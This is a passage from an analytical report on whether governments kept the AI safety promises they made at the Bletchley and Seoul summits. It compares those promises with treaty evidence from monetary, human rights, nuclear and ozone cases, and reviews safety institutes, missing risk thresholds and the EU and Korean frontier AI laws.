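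Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. The governments that sign are those that intend to comply, but in a crisis they did not foresee, they may hold back from restrictions because their reputation is at stake. They also objected that one variable in von Stein's model predicted almost perfectly which countries had accepted, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they reran the model with selection switched off, the effect a year after the last restriction rose only from about 13 points to 16. They attributed most of the gap between her result and Simmons's to other choices, especially how each model allowed for the passage of time.

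Their own method was to pair similar countries. For each of 66 cases in which a country had accepted the article, they searched 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not accepted it. A good match had the same recent record of restrictions and a similar estimated chance of accepting. They also measured political will indirectly, by whether the country had opened itself to capital flows and joined the GATT or the World Trade Organization. Depending on how they filled gaps in the data, they found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 cases.

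| Estimate | Point at which the effect applies | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | two years after the last restriction | 27 points |
| Von Stein | first year without restrictions | 13 points |
| Von Stein | later years | almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | year of accepting | 17.7 points (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins | year after accepting | 24.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 43.1) |

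The matched estimates are easier to follow than von Stein's, but their intervals are wide, and matching cannot remove the influence of unmeasured motives, which was her original objection. The promise probably constrained governments somewhat for a few years. On either estimate, though, its causal effect was much smaller than its association with policy. An observer in 1990 who knew only that a country had accepted Article VIII could have made a good guess about its policy, largely because the IMF had vetted the country first.

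Even this legal and permanent promise depended partly on who was in office. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that governments' likelihood of complying with commitments on open capital markets changed when the executive branch moved to the left or the right. A summit endorsement should be even easier for a new government to ignore.

### Human rights treaties and empty promises

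Investors can lose money when a government breaks a monetary promise. Human rights treaties are more like summit declarations, because few people abroad are directly harmed when a government breaks them by mistreating its own citizens.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared ratification with practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years and in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified generally behaved better than those that had not, but many still broke the rules. After she controlled for other factors, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected. In a popular account of the work, Hathaway reported that countries in the Convention against Torture were on average almost indistinguishable from countries outside it. Algeria, China and Turkey were among the ratifiers with well-documented abuses.

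Her explanation is that a treaty lets a government express a position as well as bind itself. Where monitoring is weak, governments can get credit for ratifying, and ratifying may relieve some of the pressure for real change. But her data can't establish that ratification made any government worse. Troubled governments may be more inclined to ratify, and ratifying may draw closer scrutiny, so that outsiders record more of a country's abuses.

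In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui examined records of government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as window dressing and sometimes became more repressive afterwards, which they called the paradox of empty promises. They also found that links to international civil society, such as membership of international non-governmental organisations, were associated with better human rights practice. Campaigners could appeal to a standard that governments had endorsed, even insincerely. A declaration on AI might work the same way, but campaigners need room to operate, and several Bletchley signatories give them little.

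### National pledges on nuclear security and climate

The Nuclear Security Summits are closer in form to the AI summits. Between 2010 and 2016 world leaders met four times, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They issued non-binding communiqués, much as governments did at Bletchley. Many governments also brought their own promises, which diplomats called "house gifts", such as shipping out highly enriched uranium, converting a research reactor to safer fuel, or ratifying a treaty.

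Before the second summit, two American non-governmental organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, reviewed the promises made at the first. They counted 67 promises by 30 governments and judged that about 80% were complete. Ukraine, for instance, had promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left the country in March 2012.

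A fulfilment rate of 80% is impressive for promises without legal force, but the objection that Downs and colleagues raised fully applies. Governments wrote their own pledges and could choose things already under way. Chile removed its last highly enriched uranium, with American help, weeks before the leaders first met, and would surely have done so without a summit. Nobody has a matched group of governments that attended and pledged nothing for comparison. The next summit probably did hurry some governments along, because leaders would soon have to face the others who had heard their promises. But the summits, and the deadlines they set, ended in 2016, after Russia had stayed away from the last one.

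Governments make similar pledges under the Paris climate agreement, where each sets its own target for emissions and a date for reaching it. Most of those dates are years away, so researchers have had to judge the pledges before the results are known. For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 experts in climate diplomacy and science. The experts rated Europe's pledges as both ambitious and credible, and they tended to trust countries with strong political institutions. The ratings for Europe are mild evidence that ambitious promises are not always empty, but the survey measured only opinion, and experts may trust a country because of its general reputation. In Melnick's model, by contrast, voters learn nothing from ambitious pledges.

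The experts' emphasis on institutions fits Simmons's result for the rule of law. In both cases, outsiders could learn more from how a government normally treats its commitments than from the fact that it had made one.

### How a weak ozone treaty became a strong one

The best argument for vague declarations is that governments sometimes follow them with firmer commitments. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, agreed in March 1985, was a treaty and so more formal than anything signed at Bletchley, but it committed governments to little beyond cooperating on research and monitoring. It set no limits on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone. Two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out those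 CFCs altogether.

Part of the explanation is that the Vienna negotiators, having failed to agree on limits, resolved to keep working towards a protocol and aimed to finish it in 1987. By luck, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica within two months, which made the talks more urgent. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to expect that it could sell substitutes. The parties to the Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by leaving the cuts to others.

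Downs and colleagues cite economists who calculated that the Montreal Protocol may have added little to what governments would have done separately, and they note that most of the reduction in emissions came before ratification. If so, the Protocol mostly formalized a change that science, public alarm and the prospect of substitutes had already brought about. This criticism is fair for the cuts agreed in 1987, but it hardly addresses the complete phase-out agreed in 1990, which went much further.

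The same paper also says that technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Ozone fits that remark well, because the Vienna Convention gave governments a place to negotiate once they wanted limits but deserves little credit for making them want limits. Ozone is also famous because it succeeded, whereas the Mediterranean plan began with a similarly undemanding consensus and the pollution got worse.

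### What carries over to AI

A few companies make nearly all frontier AI, as was the case with CFCs, which helps regulators. But regulators could measure CFC production in tonnes, while governments have no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a frontier developer has no obvious substitute that would be equally profitable and safe. The Bletchley signatories, unlike the Vienna negotiators, also set no deadline for agreeing on a text that contains limits.

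Even on Simmons's reading, Article VIII gives little reason for optimism about summit endorsements. The IMF checked countries before urging them to accept, the promise was precise, and outsiders could see violations in published data. The Bletchley Declaration had no entry conditions and no promise that outsiders could check. A summit endorsement should therefore predict policy less well than acceptance of Article VIII did, and it is even less likely to change policy.

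The influence of neighbours may carry over better to AI. In Simmons's data, a country was more likely to accept the rule, and then to keep it, when others in its region had done the same. She attributes this to competition for business, and governments that compete for AI investment may likewise watch one another. If a government's main rivals pass a frontier law, passing its own puts it at less of a disadvantage. But governments that see their rivals dropping rules also have a reason to drop theirs.

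On balance, the evidence suggests that specific, dated pledges that someone tracks do better than shared statements of concern. The tanker case is the strongest evidence, because the aim stayed the same while the type of rule changed. The nuclear pledges are weaker evidence, because governments picked their own targets and may have picked easy ones. Even so, outsiders can at least find out whether a government kept such a pledge. An AI equivalent would be a promise by a named government to pass a stated law, or to fund its safety institute at a stated level, before the next summit.

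Even if governments kept such pledges, that would be weak evidence that they were willing to agree to a treaty. The four Nuclear Security Summits created no new treaty, although governments carried out most of what they had pledged at the first. The leaders did press more countries to ratify a 2005 amendment to an existing convention on protecting nuclear material, and the amendment came into force in May 2016. But negotiators had finished that text five years before the first summit, and governments at Bletchley had no comparable AI text ready to sign.

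## What signatories delivered: the science report, the safety institutes and the missing risk thresholds

The Bletchley and Seoul signatories made a few joint promises that an outsider can check: to support a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, link their safety institutes in a network, and look for thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be severe. The report required almost nothing of each signatory. The network required more, since a government needs an institute before it can link one to others. Thresholds would have been the most demanding, because a government that has said where severe risk begins must act, or explain why it hasn't, when a company builds a model past that point.

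### The scientific report

The signatories at Bletchley put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks" on their agenda, in the text the UK Government published. The week before, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had proposed doing this through a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. He told the summit that every country had committed to nominate experts (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

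The terms are in the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), a short statement by the summit's chair. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had won the Turing Award, to lead the work, and it offered to run the secretariat. The researchers would summarise existing studies, make no recommendations on policy, and publish before the next summit. (The countries listed as agreeing to this include Mexico, which is not on the declaration's own list.)

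Bengio's team kept to the timetable. They published an interim version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and looked forward to receiving the full version before the next summit in France. The full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris summit, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

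Signatories have kept their promise to support the science report more consistently than any other summit promise, but it was also the easiest to keep. A signatory had to nominate an expert but did not have to run anything, and the report was never going to make recommendations that a government could object to. Even so, the United States, which had supported the 2025 edition under its previous administration, reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition.

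The leaders at Seoul also said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". That would matter more than the report's existence, but evidence of it is much harder to find. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition to Parliament. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he tells members that the danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But Kyle was defending an institute that Britain had founded more than a year before the full report came out, so the report can't have been the reason for founding it.

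### The network of institutes

The Bletchley signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU narrowed this to a network of "key partners". Under the annex to their declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, the signatories "may" share information about models, monitor safety incidents, jointly build tests and data sets, and set up shared technical resources.

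The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya joined without having signed the annex, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not founding members. The members have since run several joint tests of AI models, so the leaders did what they said they would.

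The network is smaller than the Bletchley text suggested, though. Its ten founding members amount to about a third of the governments that signed at Bletchley, and they do not include China or India. Members also differ in what they can do with a test result. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) pointed out that the EU's AI Office can use legal powers and the British institute cannot. They expected the network's success to depend on whether its members' methods work together despite such differences.

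In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

### The thresholds that did not appear

The Seoul ministers were most specific about thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit", which France held nine months later. They also listed some criteria, including a model's capabilities, its safeguards, how people might misuse it and how widely it would spread.

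British officials put this more firmly than the text the ministers had signed, which set out a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals. The UK Government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". According to The Independent, a British minister told reporters that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

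No joint proposal on risk thresholds from these governments is publicly known, from before the Paris summit or since. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, consulted the public on thresholds in summer 2024, which shows that some officials were working on the problem. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration includes anything on thresholds.

The companies did better. Sixteen of them made their own commitments in Seoul, and by the Paris summit several, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had published frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act also had a threshold, based on the computing power used in training. But each company wrote its own thresholds and the EU wrote one for its own market, so there is no shared threshold of the kind the ministers had in mind.

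In Paris, the governments published no draft thresholds, progress note or new deadline. I would expect at least one of these if they were merely stuck, although nine months is a short time to invent a measure of how dangerous a model is and get 27 countries and the EU to accept it. By then the host had changed the summit's theme, and the American administration was three weeks old.

Strictly speaking, the ministers broke no promise, because they had only stated an ambition. But the ambition specified a subject, a date and a summit, so it should have given critics their best chance to shame governments with their own words. Most of the same governments signed the next declaration without mentioning the missing proposals, and they faced no visible consequences.

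### What the institutes have to work with

Safety institutes are better evidence that a government is serious than the report or the thresholds, because it has to spend money on them. On the second day at Bletchley, the EU and the ten countries that would later sign the Seoul Declaration said they planned to invest in public capacity for testing AI, "depending on their circumstances". They also planned to share results, where they safely could, with countries where a model would be deployed, according to the UK Government's statement on safety testing.

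The table lists the safety institute of each signatory that has one, along with China's nearest counterpart. Most of the 2024 figures come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

| Signatory and body | Start | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023, from a taskforce of April 2023 | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in 2026 | over 100 technical staff | none | yes, by agreement with developers |
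| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | about a dozen in 2024; less than a third of the UK's in 2026 | none | yes, by agreement with developers |
| EU: AI Office | early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | unclear | enforces the AI Act | unclear |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | unclear | unclear | none | unclear |
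| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | named as the institute in May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, for the original centre | unclear | none | unclear |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | funded April 2024, opened November 2024 | C$50 million | unclear | none | unclear |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | unclear | unclear | none | unclear |
| France: national institute for AI evaluation and security | January 2025 | unclear; shares the work among existing agencies | unclear | none | unclear |
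| India: AI Safety Institute | announced January 2025 | unclear; works through partner institutions | unclear | none | unclear |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | unclear; a group of existing institutions | unclear | none | unclear |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | unclear | none | unclear |

The pianist argument gives an outsider reason to suspect that most of the "unclear" entries are small, though some may just be hard to find.

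Several governments also met the promise by giving a new title to something they already had. Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its safety institute, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether the centre's work had changed. They had the same doubt about a looser Chinese network that came before the association in the table. They wrote that its projects might be work the member institutions would have done anyway, an objection Downs and colleagues also made to treaties.

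#### Britain and the United States

The two best-documented institutes, the American and the British, have very different budgets. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 30 November that the American body gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios differ because Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the American total for the year to about $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million, which fits the £66 million per financial year that the AI Security Institute gives. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, so Britain spends something like sixty times as much as a share of national income.

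The funding gap between the British and American institutes may widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the British institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the money was in his Budget. The American body has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would raise this to $20 million a year and write the body into law. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the body needs closer to $100 million, and President Trump's science adviser agreed that it needs more resources.

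On access to models, the two are closer. Before Bletchley, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe, companies briefed officials on the risks of their models and officials had to take their word for it. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had been among "only a handful of organisations" to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American body had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, as the agency said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the body.)

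Both testing bodies depend on the companies' consent, and neither can stop a release. According to Transformer's June 2026 account, the American body seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but the tests appear to have had little influence on that decision, which came out of a contest between the president's advisers. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the testers. The British institute also lacks this authority, but its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their recent models, but none found by the American body.

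### Whether the work changed with the names

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

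That is mostly true. Staff would still study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team run jointly with the Home Office would work on criminal misuse, such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle ruled out work centred on bias and freedom of speech. "Always" slightly overstates it, since the governments that met on the second day at Bletchley wanted to test models for societal risks as well as threats to national security. But the institute did not drop loss of control of AI, the risk people most associate with the word "safety". In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them.

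Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the staff would go on evaluating capabilities and risks. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That description was fair for nearly a year, and most of the 40 evaluations may date from then.

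The larger changes came in 2026, though the name stayed the same. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department made Arvind Raman, who already led the office above CAISI, acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In May the department removed the details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

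Some time between August and 12 October, the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and by 30 September NIST had also retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three of the body's senior officials would move to the White House. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the body's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could now bury an unwelcome finding, while others think closeness to the president might bring the body more money and attention.

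Its formal tasks have changed less than its circumstances. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still has staff testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples are not exhaustive, but they omit loss of control, which the Seoul ministers had counted as a severe risk. Under the new name, NIST has also published guidance on how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI systems, but advice to companies is no substitute for publishing what the testers found in a company's model.

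The institutes' names alone were therefore a misleading guide to both countries. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name but received more money, and the American one lost most of its public output while its name stayed the same.

### Which came first, the signature or the institute

Signing the Bletchley Declaration can't have caused Britain and the US to create their safety institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* traces the British institute to a taskforce set up seven months before the summit. The US announced its institute in the same week as the summit, so officials must have planned it earlier. In Britain's case the influence probably ran the other way. The government had already decided to test frontier models when it hosted the summit, and the declaration recommended similar work, calling for tools for safety testing and "relevant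 public sector capability".

Work on the EU's AI Office began even earlier, in 2021, when officials started designing an institution to govern AI. The office opened after the EU had agreed on its AI Act.

The best counter-argument is that other states copied the British. Mohanty and Bharadwaj call this the "Bletchley effect" and say the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed the UK. Araujo and colleagues, who studied the early institutes more closely, judged that the British process leading up to the summit heavily influenced the American and Japanese bodies. Otherwise it is hard to explain why governments that had never had such a body gave it the same name and the same main job, testing advanced models, and why the first few all left it without regulatory powers. They also tended to announce news about their institutes at the summits.

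The Seoul annex of May 2024 is the best text for using dates to tell screening from constraint, because its signatories commended the creation of safety institutes. Of its ten countries, the UK, the US and Japan already had an institute, and Canada had announced funding for one. Singapore named its institute in the month of the summit. South Korea, France and Australia followed between six and eighteen months later, while Germany and Italy have no comparable institute. Of the 18 Bletchley countries that did not sign the annex, only India and China appear in the table above.

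So signing the annex is a good predictor of having an institute. Eight of the ten signatories have one, against two of the 18 non-signatories. About half of that success is screening, because four of the eight had acted or budgeted before they signed. The three later cases fit constraint better, and Australia's is the most interesting because its government had eighteen months to drop the idea. But they also fit imitation. A government that saw its allies testing models and meeting in a network had a reason to want to join them, whether or not its leader had signed anything. India did not sign the annex but announced an institute eight months later.

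Copying the British institute is only a limited guide to what a government would accept abroad. The American body was also modelled on the British one, but one of its current tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

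## Binding rules on advanced AI in the EU, South Korea, Japan, China and India

Hardly any of the safety institutes can order a company to do anything, so governments must legislate to bind frontier developers. Of the five signatories covered here, the EU and South Korea have laws on frontier AI, though a company that breaks the Korean one risks very little. Japan's AI law has no penalties. China's binding rules mainly cover the content AI systems produce for the public, and India has chosen not to pass an AI law.

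The European and Korean laws identify frontier models partly by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations, used to train them. Written out, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Signatory | Main rules on advanced AI | In force | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | covered, among other harms |
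| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | 30 million won, with no fines before January 2027 | partly covered |
| Japan | AI promotion law | September 2025 | none | none | not covered |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | public services able to influence opinion | suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | only in voluntary guidance |
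| India | none; guidelines of November 2025 | not applicable | none | none | only in voluntary guidance |

### The EU's duties for the largest models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for a program that sorts job applicants and none for a spam filter, and it had no rules for general-purpose models. That looked like a gap after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models", the broad models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Parliament and the member governments agreed on a final deal in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

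Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Companies face further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that amount for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a company can argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can revise the criteria as the technology develops.

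A company with a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission. Under Article 55 it must also test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models on the market before then (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Companies have until August 2027 to bring those older models into compliance.

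For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Developers still do not need a licence before they release a model. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them.

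The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows. The companies with models above the Act's threshold are mostly American or Chinese, and France's Mistral is the best-known European developer. Because the EU is mainly regulating foreign companies, the Act is politically easier for European politicians than an equally strict law would be for American ones. It is therefore weaker evidence of how worried European politicians are.

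The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is much broader than catastrophic risk. It includes harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale, so a flood of discriminatory content might count. The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is narrower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the Code with Chinese and American rules, lists four risks to which the Code gives special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

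Companies that follow the Code define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that no existing model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier they have reached. They also report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show by other means that it meets the binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused.

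Work on the EU's AI Act began two and a half years before the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Parliament voted for duties on foundation models five months before, so signing can't have caused either. Negotiators were also discussing a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models in October 2023, before the summit opened.

The drafters of the EU AI Act almost certainly took a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration contains the same 14 words. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but they guide how the articles are interpreted, and this one also lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that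 copy themselves. This is modest evidence that the summit made a law that was already being drafted more specific.

### Three signatories against binding rules

France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names. Less than three weeks later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported on a joint paper about the AI Act in which the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they opposed any statutory regulation of these models. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. They would face no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

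The governments' stated reason, quoted by TechInformed, was that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology ...". This is hard to reconcile with the declaration they had just signed at Bletchley, in which they traced the danger to the capabilities of the models themselves. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is dangerous whatever product it is used in.

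They had kept to the Bletchley declaration, though, since a code of conduct with model cards would have counted as one of its "risk-based policies". France and Germany had an obvious commercial motive, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American developers and had argued against the rules. Spain, which had also signed at Bletchley, was chairing the member states' side of the talks and looking for a compromise on binding duties. Its position differed from Italy's although both had signed, so a signature did not show where a government stood on binding rules.

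Parliament refused to drop the duties, and the December deal kept them. France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted, because companies can rely on a code of practice to show compliance and the fines came two years after the law. All 27 member states endorsed the deal in February 2024. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the leaders of the three countries joined the Seoul Declaration.

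France, Germany and Italy were reluctant to accept the AI Act, and the pressure on them came from the EU's legislative procedure, which gives Parliament an equal say with the Council. Together the three countries have nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more state to block the law in the Council. They evidently found the compromise tolerable, and nothing in the public record suggests that they accepted it because they had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

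### What the 2026 Omnibus left alone

Two years later the EU amended the Act under pressure from companies that found it burdensome. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), six days before a large part of the original Act was due to apply.

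That part concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Legislators moved the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They said the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. They also softened the duty to train staff in AI and banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

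Legislators did not change Article 55, which sets the duties on models with systemic risk, or the threshold for systemic risk, the Commission's powers over model developers or the fines. Their only change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerned codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act. Instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators noted that codes have "limited legal effect".

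The Omnibus tightened supervision of the largest AI companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot run by the company that developed its model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records, question staff, and order it to give access to the system. A company that resists can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. These new powers apply to AI systems, while the Commission's separate powers over models come from the original Act.

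Reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" are therefore a poor guide to its position on catastrophic risk, because the delay left the frontier duties, which cover severe risk, in place. European governments did not necessarily fear frontier models more than biased hiring software, since the frontier duties were also less burdensome. Those duties fall on a few large developers, and one office in Brussels enforces them, whereas the high-risk rules would have fallen on thousands of European firms and needed authorities in 27 countries.

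### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after Seoul hosted the second summit. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting research, data centres and start-ups. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and those that offer "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, energy and lending must manage the risks.

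Article 32 requires a developer whose system passes a threshold of training compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act leaves the threshold to the government, which set it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The government also limited the duty to systems that use the most advanced technology and whose risks have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Officials reportedly knew of no system that met all three conditions when the law took effect, so the duty was largely preparation for future models.

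The text does not name biological weapons or loss of control. The condition about broad and serious effects on life suggests the same kind of harm as the Seoul ministers' statement, but a developer could assess only the risks of fraud and bias and claim to have complied. South Korea also has nothing as detailed as the EU's Code on what an adequate assessment contains.

The Korean and European laws differ most in their penalties. The largest Korean fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest European fine would be more than 30,000 times that. A developer that neglects the Korean law's safety duty can be fined only if it ignores a ministry order to correct the problem or suspend the service, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect. A suspension order might worry a developer more than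 a fine, if officials were willing to issue one against a popular foreign service.

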